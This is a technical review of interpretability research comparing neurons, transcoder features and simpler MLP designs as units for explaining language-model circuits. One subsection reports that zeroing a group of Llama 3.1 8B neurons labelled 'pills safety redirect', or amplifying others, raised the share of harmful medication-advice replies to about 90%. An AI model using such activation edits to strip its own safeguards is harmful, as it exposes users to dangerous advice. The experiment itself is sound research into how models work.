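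This suggests that some neurons detect a plural subject, attention heads then move that information forward, and later neurons promote a matching verb. But the automatic descriptions of the neurons can miss their role. Each neuron has one description for its positive activations and another for its negative ones. The layer 17 neuron activates positively on plural nouns, but its positive description mentions words for qualities or categories, and only its negative description mentions a plural suffix.

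#### A conflicting result

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used RelP on three of the same sentence types and reached a different conclusion about neurons. In Pythia-70M, about 100 dictionary features accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas roughly 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half.

The attribution method can't explain the difference, since both studies used RelP. The most likely explanation is that they measured at different points in the MLP. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues followed the set-up of Marks and colleagues, and Arora and colleagues report that such comparisons had used MLP outputs. But Pythia-70M is also about a hundred times smaller than Llama 3.1 8B and has no gated MLPs, and gating might itself make neuron circuits smaller. Scoring the activations before the second linear map in Pythia-70M would help separate the effect of the measurement point from that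 of the model.

### Edges between neurons

A list of 200 neurons doesn't show how they work together. To connect two of them, Arora and colleagues calculate how much of a later neuron's activation v_t comes from an earlier neuron with activation v_s:

edge(s → t) = v_s × ∂v_t/∂v_s,

again with the gradient from the replacement model. They then convert this into a share of the later neuron's effect on the output:

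flow(s → t) = edge(s → t) / v_t × RelP(v_t).

Suppose neuron C has an activation of 3, of which 1 comes directly from neuron A and 2 from neuron B. If C's score is 0.6, the flows are 0.2 from A and 0.4 from B. Dividing by v_t also keeps A's share positive when its contribution and C's activation are both negative. If C's activation were −3 and A had contributed −1, A would still account for a third of it.

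The researchers stop gradients at the MLP layers between the two neurons so that each edge measures only a direct effect. In the same example, suppose half of B's activation comes from A. Without the stops, the edge from A to C also includes half of B's contribution and grows to 2. The edge from B to C is still 2, so the two edges add up to 4, although C's activation is only 3. With the stops, A's influence through B appears instead as an edge from A to B followed by one from B to C.

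An edge between two neurons can still run through attention heads, and it must when the neurons are at different token positions. The circuit diagram then shows a line between the neurons but not which heads carried the information.

To test the edges, the researchers took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and kept only the strongest connections between them. With about 100,000 edges, the circuit had over 80% faithfulness on the agreement task. They call this 10% of the candidate edges, but it would be 20% of the 500,000 they give as the maximum number of candidates. Both integrated gradients and RelP without the stops did worse. This is good evidence for the way the method ranks edges, but 100,000 edges, an average of 100 per neuron, are too many for anyone to read.

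### The state-capitals circuit

Arora and colleagues then traced how the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B answers 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier found a circuit for this in one of their Claude models, using transcoders that write to several layers. Arora and colleagues tested whether ordinary neurons would show the same steps.

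The target was the sum of the five highest logits, and the circuit included every neuron whose score was at least 0.5% of that sum. Unlike a logit difference, this sum doesn't compare the right answer with a wrong one, so a neuron that raises all five logits also qualifies.

For the Dallas question, the method found 257 neurons. The researchers chose 23 of them by hand because their automatic descriptions seemed especially meaningful, and sorted them into six groups that match the categories from the earlier study:

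- "capital" (6 neurons)
- "state" (6)
- "Dallas" (2)
- "Texas" (2)
- "say a capital" (4)
- "say Austin" (3).

They tested each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4, chosen separately for each group. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", in ways that fitted the other five groups' labels. For example, with the "Texas" neurons suppressed, the model still named a state capital, but not Austin.

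The "say a capital" group includes neuron 8079 in layer 23. Varying this neuron's activation between zero and twice its normal value was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the dataset's 50 questions. This is stronger evidence than the group results because it covers many questions and stays close to normal activations.

The agreement between the two studies is less striking than it looks because the researchers knew which six categories they were looking for and left out 234 of the 257 neurons. The result shows that the expected steps are present, but not that they make up the whole circuit. Setting activations to values as extreme as −4 times normal may also push the model into states that no text would produce.

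They also excluded 12 neurons that appeared in every dataset and at many token positions. Since these neurons are always active, they don't seem to carry information about the particular question. They could still supply a constant that later neurons depend on, and ablating them would test this.

#### Labels that fit the prompt too closely

The same study looked for neurons that represent a language, using 54 prompts in nine languages that ask for the opposite of a word. Hundreds of neurons had attribution scores that separated one language from the others almost perfectly. But the description of one of the best neurons for English mentions the word "Answer", and one of the best for German responds to "Ant", probably from "Antwort", the German word for "answer". Both neurons may detect a word in the prompt template rather than the language. Testing several wordings of the prompt in each language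 would show which they detect.

The study had a better control for addition. Remainders after division by 3 or 7 shouldn't matter when a model adds ordinary decimal numbers, and the researchers found no neurons whose scores tracked those remainders well.

### Why heads attend where they do

RelP can show what a head carried from one position to another, but not why the head attended to the source position, because it treats attention patterns as constants. In the capitals circuit, where information about Texas has to reach the end of the prompt, the edges show only which neurons supplied that information and which ones used it.

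This gap is serious for the indirect-object task, where the S-inhibition heads make the name mover heads attend less to "John". Suppose an MLP neuron at the second "John" strengthens the signal that the S-inhibition heads pick up. If that signal affects the answer only by changing where the name movers attend, RelP gives the neuron a score of zero, even though ablating it would change the answer. A trace from the logits could therefore miss neurons that are important to the circuit.

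RelP's high correlations on the same task are consistent with this, because they compare whole layers, and a few components with large effects can dominate a correlation.

A researcher could look for such neurons by starting not from the output but from the pre-softmax score with which a name mover head attends to "John", and calculating how much each earlier neuron raises or lowers that score. Anthropic researchers have traced attention in a similar way with learned features, but Arora, Wu and colleagues write in *ADAG* (2026) that they had not yet studied this for MLP neurons.

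### ADAG: grouping and describing neurons automatically

Hundreds of neurons are too many to interpret by hand for every prompt. ADAG, released in April 2026, is meant to automate the analysis that followed tracing in the capitals study. It uses the same tracing method and comes from the same research group, so it isn't an independent replication. Its code is much faster, though, and traced 10,000 addition problems in Llama 3.1 8B in about six hours on four GPUs. The group also applied it to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

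The pipeline has four steps:

1. Trace a circuit for each prompt in a dataset.
2. Give each neuron two profiles for each prompt. One shows how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation, and the other shows how much the neuron contributed to each of the top output logits.
3. Group neurons with similar profiles.
4. Have a language model describe each group, then score the description by how well another model can use it to predict the profiles.

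The profiles replace the usual method of looking at the words just before a neuron's strongest activations. In a random sample of neurons from Llama 3.1 8B, the eight preceding tokens explained the activation well only in the first three layers. A neuron's effects can also appear much later in the text. More than half the time, the layer 0 neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier token position.

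Arora and colleagues compare two neurons by calculating the cosine similarity of their input profiles (a) and of their output profiles (b), replacing negative values with zero, and taking the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b). Neurons with an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.6 score 0.72. If the output similarity is −0.8 instead, they score zero, because two neurons that respond to the same words but push the output in opposite directions shouldn't be grouped together. The method then averages the scores over the prompts in which both neurons appear.

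For the capitals dataset, the researchers chose 64 groups. The groups were fairly even in size and almost never mixed neurons with opposite effects, but they weren't clearly separated, so many of the boundaries are somewhat arbitrary. The silhouette score, which compares similarity within groups to similarity between groups on a scale from −1 to 1, was only 0.19.

#### How good the descriptions are

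The researchers compared a language model's descriptions with an expert's on eight groups assembled by hand. For the input profiles, the average scores were almost equal, at 0.774 for the language model and 0.779 for the expert. For the output profiles, the language model scored 0.812 and the expert 0.648. The comparison favours the language model because it could submit the best of 20 attempts, chosen using the same scoring method.

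Short labels for the groups are less consistent. The appendix calls one group "western state capitals" in one table and "Montana capitals" in another. It calls a second group "not factual city answers" in the first table and "not Phoenix Arizona" in the other. Such labels can suggest experiments, but they are too imprecise to count as findings.

Setting groups of neurons to zero gives a more direct test. On the Dallas question, the results were:

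| Group set to zero | Probability of "Austin" | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | Not reported |
| "Capital city first token" | Below 0.2% | "Texas", 93.4% |
| "Dallas Texas" | 52.7% | "Oklahoma", 22.1% |
| "Capital city initiation" | 87.9% | "Texas", 9.3% |
| "Not southern capitals" | 98.4% | "Texas", 1.2% |

The first two ablations support the account of two separate steps. Without the neurons for capitals, the model outputs the state, and without those for Dallas and Texas, its predictions include other states and their capitals. Ablating each of the other 21 groups tested on this question left "Austin" between 94% and 97%. Showing whether these groups are unnecessary would require ablating them together.

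A group's effect can also vary between questions. In a question whose right answer is Atlanta, zeroing the group labelled "state name bias" put "Atlanta" ahead of "Georgia", as expected from its label. In the California question, zeroing the same group lowered "Sacramento" to 74.2%, while zeroing most other groups left it above 93%.

#### A test on harmful medical advice

The researchers also applied the pipeline to a prompt that sometimes gets Llama 3.1 8B to give dangerous advice about medication. They traced more than 150 variants of the prompt, sorted the neurons into 20 groups and changed one group at a time while the model wrote 50 replies. When they changed no neurons, 28% of the replies were harmful.

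Zeroing a group of 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect" raised the share of harmful replies to 88%. Doubling the activations of 23 neurons that respond to the word "ridiculous" raised it to 90%. Both changes also did some general damage, raising the share of incoherent replies from about 5% to 21% in the first case and 13% in the second. The effects on harmful replies still match the attribution scores. Across the variants, harmful replies were less common when the first group had a high score and more common when the second did.

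For another group of neurons, "medication safety deflection", the attribution scores were misleading. When the researchers set these neurons to zero, none of the 50 replies was harmful, and when they doubled the activations, 38% were. The scores had suggested the opposite effect, because variants with a high score for this group tended to produce fewer harmful replies.

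## Are single neurons adequate units of explanation?

Tracing produces a list of neurons, but each neuron still needs a description, and many don't fit a single one. The baseball neuron in Pythia, for example, also responded to "External" in "External Links". A circuit diagram that includes such a neuron shows that it matters but not what information it contributes. Arora and colleagues found a short list of neurons for subject-verb agreement, but the list's length doesn't make the neurons on it easier to understand.

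The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a model with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over several neurons. Olah and his co-authors had already suspected this. A circuit made of neurons can then be wrong because a neuron's label describes only one of its uses, or because a concept that the behaviour depends on has no neuron of its own. Many researchers have therefore stopped using neurons as units and train a second network to supply better ones.

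### The case for learned replacements

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, proposed replacing each MLP layer with a transcoder, which computes

TC(x) = W_dec ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec.

A transcoder has the form of an ordinary MLP layer, but with many more hidden units, called features. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output. The transcoder is trained to match the MLP's output, with a penalty on the total activation of its features, so only a few are active on any token. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept.

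Dunefsky and colleagues also wanted connections between features that hold for every input. Earlier studies had used sparse autoencoders, which leave the original MLP in place between the features they learn. An experiment on one sentence may show that a feature for Polish surnames activates a feature after the MLP, but not whether English surnames would do the same. With transcoders, an earlier feature's direct contribution to a later one at the same token is

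earlier feature's activation × (its decoder vector · the later feature's encoder vector).

The dot product depends only on the weights. If it is 0.4, an activation of 3 contributes 1.2 and an activation of 1 contributes 0.4, whatever the text. This is an advantage over sparse autoencoders but not over neurons. A neuron's input and output weights give the same kind of product (in a gated MLP, one for each of its two input weight vectors), so the argument against neurons rests on polysemanticity.

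Dunefsky and colleagues compared neurons with transcoder features on MLP 10 of the greater-than circuit. They ranked each kind of unit by how much its activations varied over 100 start years, kept the top few and set the rest to zero. With fewer than 24 units, the features did better, and a handful of them recovered most of the model's performance. Adding the 24th feature sharply lowered the score because it raised all years about equally. Removing it reversed most of the drop.

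This result probably overstates the advantage of the features. Setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing, whereas a neuron in GPT-2 often has a nonzero average activation that later components may depend on. Ranking by variance may also miss the neurons with the largest effects on the output. Mean ablation and ranking by causal effect would make the comparison fairer.

#### Thresholded neurons in *Circuit Tracing*

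Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads from one layer and can write to the output of that layer's MLP and every later MLP. They trained one with 10 million features on an 18-layer model. When the transcoder's output replaced the output of all the MLPs, the model's top prediction stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because the researchers had chosen prompts that the original model answered correctly with less than 80% confidence.

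For comparison, the researchers set neuron activations below a threshold to zero and tried a range of thresholds. Cross-layer and ordinary transcoders both did substantially better than these thresholded neurons on all the researchers' metrics, including interpretability and how well the units reproduced the model's output. The researchers also found that higher neuron activations were easier to interpret, and said that neurons can "still produce useful insights".

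A single threshold for the whole model may work poorly in some layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that in Qwen 3, the activation required for a neuron to rank among the most active in its layer grows about tenfold from early to late layers. But this can't fully explain why neurons do worse than transcoders, because they still did worse in Gemma 3 4B, before any correction was added, when Shabalin and Piotrowski chose neurons separately in each layer.

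Cross-layer transcoders are simpler partly because they change the order of events. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", an ordinary transcoder showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features in successive layers, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in layer 1. In the ordinary version, Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then strengthened each other. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model works this way too, the cross-layer account of its mechanism is wrong. Explaining what a particular MLP does requires the steps that this simplification removes.

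### Treating each neuron as two units

Shabalin and Piotrowski argued that neurons had looked worse than they are because researchers had not prepared them properly for the comparison. They split each gated neuron by the sign of its activation and kept only the most active neurons on each token.

A gated neuron's activation is roughly g × u when the gate reading g is large and positive, where u is the other reading. A small change to the input then changes the activation along the direction

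u × w_gate + g × w_in.

If g and u are both 4, this is 4(w_gate + w_in). If u is −4 instead, it is 4(w_in − w_gate). Strong positive activations therefore respond mainly to the sum of the two weight vectors, and strong negative ones to their difference. These two directions are nearly at right angles, so one neuron can detect two unrelated things, adding its output vector for one and subtracting it for the other. Using a single label for both would make the neuron seem less interpretable than it is.

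Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons per layer, which become 20,480 units after the split. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept between 32 and 128 of these units on each token. This turns the MLP into a narrow transcoder that needs no training.

#### Transcoder features that match neurons

They then looked for these units in 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They counted a feature as matching a neuron if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with that neuron's input and output directions. In most transcoders, such features formed a separate cluster, so the threshold isn't entirely arbitrary.

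For one set of Gemma Scope transcoders, which Google DeepMind released, the shares two-thirds of the way through the model were:

| Model | Features that match a neuron | Their share of all feature activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

The two columns differ so much because features that match neurons are active more than ten times as often as the others. These figures come from one layer per model and the looser threshold of 0.6. With a threshold of 0.7, averaged over the later half of each model, features that match neurons made up 14% to 59% of activations, and more than half for seven of the 13 transcoders. So the overlap is large, but it isn't safe to assume that most active features in a new transcoder will match neurons.

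#### Agreement with the MLP's local derivative

A transcoder can match an MLP's output but compute it differently. To compare their mechanisms, Shabalin and Piotrowski calculated the Jacobian of each, a matrix that shows how much each output dimension changes when each input dimension changes slightly. They then measured the cosine similarity between the two matrices.

In Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3. It was almost exactly the same with only the features that match neurons, and about 0.05 with only the remaining features. In late layers, the most active neurons alone did at least as well as the full transcoder.

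Features that copy neurons have some advantage in this test, because the MLP's Jacobian is a sum with one term per neuron. But a transcoder that imitates the MLP faithfully should add up to roughly the same matrix whatever its units are, and the sum of the remaining features is far from that matrix. These features may help the transcoder reproduce the MLP's output on ordinary text without showing how the MLP would respond to changes in its input. However, the test only covers very small changes, and even the full transcoder's similarity of 0.3 is low.

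#### Agreement between training runs

If a feature reflects something in the model, a second transcoder trained from a different random starting point should find it again. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, using TopK transcoders that keep the 64 strongest features on each token. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 recurred in the second run, and 7,600 of those matched neurons. With a million features, only about 22,000 recurred, close to the MLP's 20,480 units, and just under half of the recurring features matched neurons.

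Many of the other features had also barely moved from their random starting directions. When the researchers started the encoder vectors at neuron directions instead, the share of features whose encoder vector resembled a neuron's direction rose from 11% to 92%, with little loss of accuracy. Training therefore only partly determines many of these directions, and a convincing label for a feature may reflect its arbitrary starting direction.

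JumpReLU transcoders, another common design, learn a separate activation threshold for each feature and give different results. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's own runs with about 262,000 features, 67,000 features recurred but only 13,000 matched neurons, so at least four-fifths of the recurring features didn't match one. In the only run with saved starting weights, the features had also mostly moved away from those weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain what these recurring features represent. Most of the open transcoders in their comparison, including Gemma Scope, use JumpReLU, so recurrence is a weaker argument for neurons than the TopK results suggest.

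#### The addition neurons again

Transcoder features can be tested against the 28 known addition neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. In one of three transcoders for the same layer, 87 features wrote along the directions that hold the sum, and 63 of them each wrote nearly the same thing as one of the neurons. Removing all 87 lowered accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%, nearly as much as removing the neurons did.

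Shabalin and Piotrowski regard the other 24 features as artefacts of training, because removing only those 24 had no noticeable effect. But removing only the 63 close matches lowered accuracy to 75.2%, a much smaller drop than removing all 87 caused. Some of the 24 therefore seem to matter once the close matches are gone, perhaps because the two groups write overlapping information. The neurons give a simpler account of this layer, with 28 units instead of 87.

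### What counts against neurons

The same study contains the best recent evidence that neurons are sometimes the wrong units. The evidence covers both how well neurons reproduce the model's behavior and what they represent.

#### Reproducing the layer and the predictions

Keeping only the most active neurons reproduces the MLP's output poorly. In Gemma 3 4B, the error was larger than the variance of the output, so always predicting the average output would have been more accurate. Keeping only these neurons also changed the model's predictions more than using transcoders did.

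Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a linear map to correct each layer's output after the pruning. With this correction, the model's predictions stayed closer to those of the original model than they did with transcoders, and the result held for other models. The layer's output was still reconstructed much less accurately than with transcoders. They conclude that much of what transcoders add to the reconstruction isn't relevant to the model's behaviour.

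The result is less favourable to neurons than it sounds. The map for a layer of Gemma 3 4B has about 6.6 million weights, and its training directly rewarded predictions that matched the original model's, whereas a standard transcoder learns only to match the MLP's output. A similar correction might improve transcoders too. The map also changes what the neurons write, so anyone who explains a circuit with the corrected neurons has to account for the map as well.

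Neurons also did worse than the Gemma Scope transcoders, though not the TopK ones, on the replacement score. This is the share of influence on the output that a circuit graph can trace back to the input tokens rather than to unexplained error terms. A neuron graph can still be useful despite its lower score. In Gemma 3 27B, the researchers used one to select 41 neurons related to apology and distress, then multiplied those neurons' output weights by −4. The share of conversations in which the model sounded clearly distressed fell from 66% to 31%, while its scores on two general benchmarks stayed the same.

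#### Early layers and two-word phrases

Matches between features and neurons are much less common near the start of a model. In the graphs for individual prompts, features that match neurons made up at most a third of the nodes in the first third of the layers, and the share was lower among the most influential nodes.

Single neurons fail most clearly on bigrams, pairs of words such as "social security". For each of 1,500 bigrams, Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the single unit in the first six layers that best predicted whether the phrase was present. They then checked whether the phrase appeared in the text that activated this unit most strongly. It did for 75.6% of the Gemma Scope features and for none of the neurons in Gemma 3 4B.

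The information is still present in the neurons. In the first layer, a single neuron distinguished texts containing a phrase from similar texts without it, with an average score of 0.891, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Eight neurons together reached 0.991. Several neurons share the representation of the phrase, as superposition predicts. This is a serious problem for explaining a circuit that starts by recognising a name like "Michael Jordan", because the early MLPs in *Fact Finding* had to combine pairs of tokens in this way.

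A transcoder doesn't automatically solve the problem. For Qwen 3 4B, an ordinary TopK transcoder passed the same check for only 2.6% of bigrams, while a version trained with a different objective passed for 21.7%. Neurons also do better when there are more of them. In Gemma 4 26B, which divides its MLP layers into many small "experts" and uses a few on each token, expert neurons passed for 20.1%.

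High probing scores don't rule out this kind of failure. On 113 tasks such as detecting a text's sentiment or language, the best single neuron predicted the answer at least as well as the best transcoder feature in every model tested. But a neuron can predict a property because the property correlates with something else the neuron detects, as the bigram results show.

#### Weaker activations

In a test of whether units have consistent meanings, a language model received ten excerpts that activated one unit and ten that activated another, then had to match a further excerpt to one of the two units. When all the excerpts came from the strongest activations, neurons did about as well as transcoder features. When they came from the whole range of activations, neurons did noticeably worse.

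A label based on a neuron's strongest activations may therefore be wrong for the activation that a circuit actually uses. The study of Gemma 3 4B translating the Russian word for "red" shows what this can look like. Three neurons in layer 22 were active on the Russian word, but none of them was a neuron for "red":

- Neuron 5039 responds to "red" and "transparent".
- Neuron 7405 responds to words for colours and to "color" itself.
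- Neuron 10102 responds to words that sound like "red", such as "ted".

A TopK transcoder had features that responded only to "red". The decoder vector of one was approximately 0.68 times the output vector of neuron 5039 plus 0.38 times that of neuron 7405, with smaller contributions from two other neurons. This combination had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the decoder vector, versus 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone. The feature thus captures something that the neurons represent only together. In the Gemma Scope transcoder, however, the feature matching neuron 5039 responded to both "red" and "transparent", as the neuron did.

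### Two readings of the greater-than circuit

The greater-than task in GPT-2 small shows how much the choice of units can change the description of a circuit. In the original account, a few neurons in MLP 10 each favour certain years by an amount that depends on the start year, and their combined effect produces the cutoff. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes the same task with a cross-layer transcoder of 589,824 features.

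The researchers traced the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and took the features that most affected the ten likeliest next tokens. They then ran about 100 start years and plotted how much each feature raised or lowered each possible end year. Like the neurons, many features favoured later years over earlier ones. But the cutoff depended on the start year in different ways:

- One highly ranked feature promotes years above 12, and especially those above 60, whatever the start year. It promotes 62 even after 1790.
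- Another is active only for start years from 6 to 14 and promotes end years from about 10 to 30.
- A third affects the output only when the start year is 11.
- A fourth does the opposite of the task. It is active for start years below 27 and promotes end years in the same low range.

Other features followed rules with no obvious use here. One promoted even numbers after odd start years, but it activated most strongly just before the second half of pairs like "pros and cons", so it may represent contrast more generally.

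On this reading, the circuit looks more like a lookup table with separate entries for particular start years, but the method may have produced that impression. Goodfire selected the features on a single prompt with start year 11, which favours features specific to years near 11, and then picked the clearest examples by hand. The penalty on active features also favours narrow features in a transcoder, because a feature that is active for only one start year adds no penalty on prompts with other start years.

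Dunefsky and colleagues had used an ordinary transcoder and selected features across all start years. Their top features responded to ranges of start years and promoted the years that followed, which is closer to the neuron-based account. The two transcoder studies' results could differ because of the type of transcoder or the selection of features, and Goodfire suggests that more prompts might bring its result closer to the original.

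The grids measure what each unit contributes in isolation, so they don't show which description is right. Goodfire also found that some features' grids didn't match the texts that activated those features most. The third feature in the list, for example, responded to many numbers in ordinary text. A better test would be to alter the start-year information entering GPT-2's own MLPs and compare the change in its answers with two predictions, one based on the neurons and one on the features.

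### When single neurons are enough

A single neuron is an adequate unit if one description predicts its activation on every input the circuit covers, including those where it activates weakly, and if changing the neuron affects the output as the description predicts. Its responses to other texts matter only if the claim extends to those texts. For example, a neuron that responds to both "red" and "transparent" can still be an adequate unit for explaining a task in which nothing is transparent.

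Neurons are the better first choice in middle and late layers when a few strongly active ones account for most of the effect. Their labels should treat positive and negative activations separately and be based on examples from the range of activations that the task produces.

The unit of explanation should be a combination of neurons, not a single neuron, when the circuit depends on phrases or names in early layers, when many weakly active neurons share the effect, or when no important neuron separates the cases that the behaviour depends on. A transcoder can suggest which neurons to combine, but its feature explains the model only if changing that combination in the original MLP has the predicted effect.

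## Changing the MLP so that its paths can be written out

Researchers can train a model whose MLP layers have a simpler form, or replace a trained layer with a simpler function that behaves similarly. Path expansion may then continue through the layer, or each neuron may have so few connections that someone can follow them all. But an explanation of a new model applies only to that model, and a simpler replacement explains the original layer only to the extent that the two behave alike. Researchers studying a circuit in GPT-2 or Llama would still have to show that the explanation holds for that model.

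### Bilinear layers

A bilinear layer is a gated MLP without the nonlinear function. For a residual vector x, its neurons' activations are

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx),

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each neuron computes (w · x)(v · x), where w and v are its rows of W and V. Unlike GeLU, multiplication lets us split x into paths and get an exact term for every combination.

Suppose x is the sum of a token embedding and one head's output. The neuron's first reading gets 2 from the embedding and −1 from the head, and its second reading gets 1 and 3. The two readings are therefore 1 and 4, and the activation is 4. It is also the sum of four products:

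| | Second reading, from the embedding (1) | Second reading, from the head (3) |
|---|---|---|
| First reading, from the embedding (2) | 2 | 6 |
| First reading, from the head (−1) | −1 | −3 |

The activation would be 2 with the embedding alone and −3 with the head alone. The other two products, each of which needs both paths, add up to 5. With n paths, each reading has n choices, so there are n² products.

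Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, wrote out the paths of a whole one-layer transformer with a bilinear MLP. The direct path and the paths through single heads keep the terms they have in an attention-only model. The MLP adds terms that pair the embedding with itself, a head with the embedding, or a head with a head. A model with 12 heads has 13 paths into the MLP, which give 169 products, or 91 after merging those that differ only in order. Like the original expansion, this one treats attention patterns as fixed and leaves out layer normalisation.

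The mixed terms let a bilinear MLP avoid errors like "keep … in bay", which a single attention head can't avoid. A product of a head's output and the current token's embedding depends on both "keep" and "in", and the neuron's output weights connect that product to the next token. The MLP can therefore promote "mind" after "keep … in" without also promoting "bay".

Sharkey also gives a reason why ordinary MLPs can't be expanded in this way. For any nonlinear function σ, we can write σ(Wx) = m(x) ⊙ (Wx), where m(x) is σ(Wx) divided elementwise by Wx. With ReLU, m(x) is a list of ones and zeros showing which neurons are active. But the only general way to find m(x) is to run the layer, so the formula doesn't explain why those neurons are active. In a bilinear layer, m(x) is a second linear function of x.

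Sharkey left deeper models as "lengthy exercises for the reader". The second layer of such a model receives the first layer's products as well as the original paths. In the example with 12 heads, that gives 182 inputs and 33,124 products, before counting the second layer's own heads. The expansion is still exact, but it soon becomes too long to read.

### Reducing the pairs to a few directions

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, avoid listing all the pairs. They choose an output direction, such as the unembedding vector of one token, and collect the weights for every pair of input dimensions in a matrix Q. The layer's output in that direction is xᵀQx. Both sides receive the same x, so they can make Q symmetric without changing the result, and any symmetric matrix has an exact decomposition into eigenvectors e_i at right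 angles to each other:

xᵀQx = Σ_i λ_i (e_i · x)².

This sum has no mixed terms. If only a few of the eigenvalues λ_i are large, a few input directions account for most of the output.

The researchers tested the method on a puzzle with a known answer. They trained an image classifier to label a picture "true" if it resembled either a particular handwritten 1 or its black-and-white inverse. The weights had one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector was enough to do the task. Squaring suits this problem because a strong match and a strong mismatch with the eigenvector give the same result.

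The main language example comes from a six-layer model with about 33 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. A feature in one layer activates on words like "not" and promotes positive words like "good". It needs two inputs, one that signals a negation and one that would otherwise promote negative words like "sad", because neither has much effect alone.

Two eigenvectors can produce this behaviour. Let n be the strength of the negation and s the strength of the negative sentiment. Suppose one eigenvector reads (s + n)/√2 with eigenvalue λ, and the other reads (s − n)/√2 with eigenvalue −λ. Their contributions add up to

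λ(s + n)²/2 − λ(s − n)²/2 = 2λsn,

which is zero unless both inputs are present. The trained model comes close to this pattern, with one eigenvalue of 0.62 and another of −0.66 standing out from the rest. The activation predicted from these two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's real activation.

Pearce and colleagues picked this circuit by hand, but they also tested many other features in three models with up to 335 million parameters. For most features, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 on the tokens where the feature was active. This result depends on the sparse autoencoders they used to find the features. Training one 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error barely improved. So the layers may look simple or complicated depending on which output directions one examines. For a circuit whose later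 parts are known, the input weights of a later head or neuron would be a more natural choice of direction.

#### What bilinear layers cost

Small models perform only slightly worse with bilinear MLP layers. Pearce and colleagues trained models of about 30 million parameters with different MLP layers. After the same amount of text, the bilinear model had a loss of 1.337, compared with 1.321 for the type of gated layer that Llama uses. The gated model needed 6% less training data to match the bilinear model's final loss. With equal training time, the difference almost disappeared (1.337 and 1.336), because the bilinear layer is faster to compute.

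They also converted an existing model, the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama. Its gates use the function x × sigmoid(βx) with β = 1. When β is 0, the sigmoid is always ½ and the gate becomes linear. They lowered β to zero over 120 million tokens of further training, then trained the model for another 280 million. Its loss ended about 0.05 higher than that of a copy given the same training with β unchanged, and the gap was still shrinking.

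This is the most direct way to get from an existing model to one with an exact expansion. But further training can change every weight in the model, so a circuit found in the converted TinyLlama may not exist in the original. Similar losses wouldn't show that it does. To check, one would have to run the same ablations on both models and compare the results.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Another approach keeps the nonlinear function but removes most of the connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI researchers trained small models on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

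Path expansion still stops at these neurons because they use GeLU, which is nonlinear. But if a neuron reads only a few entries of the residual stream, its output depends only on those numbers, and one can work out what it does by trying combinations of their values.

One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It works as follows:

1. At the opening mark, a neuron in the first MLP produces a "quote detector" signal, which is positive for both single and double marks.
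2. A second neuron in the same layer produces a "quote type" signal, which is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
3. At the end of the string, an attention head in layer 10 uses the detector signal to find the opening mark and copies the type signal from there.
4. The copied signal raises the logit of the matching closing mark.

The MLP's part in this circuit amounts to a table with one row for each kind of mark and one column for each neuron. The researchers' diagram shows all 12 of the circuit's nodes and all 9 of its connections. The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so most of those connections play no part in this task. The researchers' account also treats the head's query as constant. To check this simplification, they fixed the query on all kinds of training text, which raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token,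 compared with 0.000147 for setting it to zero.

#### A circuit that still leaves neurons out

A second circuit decides whether to close one list or two nested ones. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, and another head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. If this account is right, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

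However, the short account omits 48 neurons in MLP layer 7 and 11 attention channels. Together these have 1,217 connections, more than four times as many as the six channels it describes. The researchers did test whether they could simplify the last MLP layer by replacing its output with a linear function of its input signal. This raised the loss by 0.000058 nats per token, while removing the output raised it by 0.000269. The layer therefore seems mostly to rescale a signal that the heads have already computed. The researchers warn that rescaling parts of a circuit by hand can hide superposition, so each rescaling needs a check of this kind.

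#### Smaller circuits at a high price

Across 20 simple coding tasks, circuits in a sparse model had about a sixteenth as many connections as circuits in a dense model with a similar training loss. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Current chips are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers, and the researchers doubt that sparse models will ever be as efficient.

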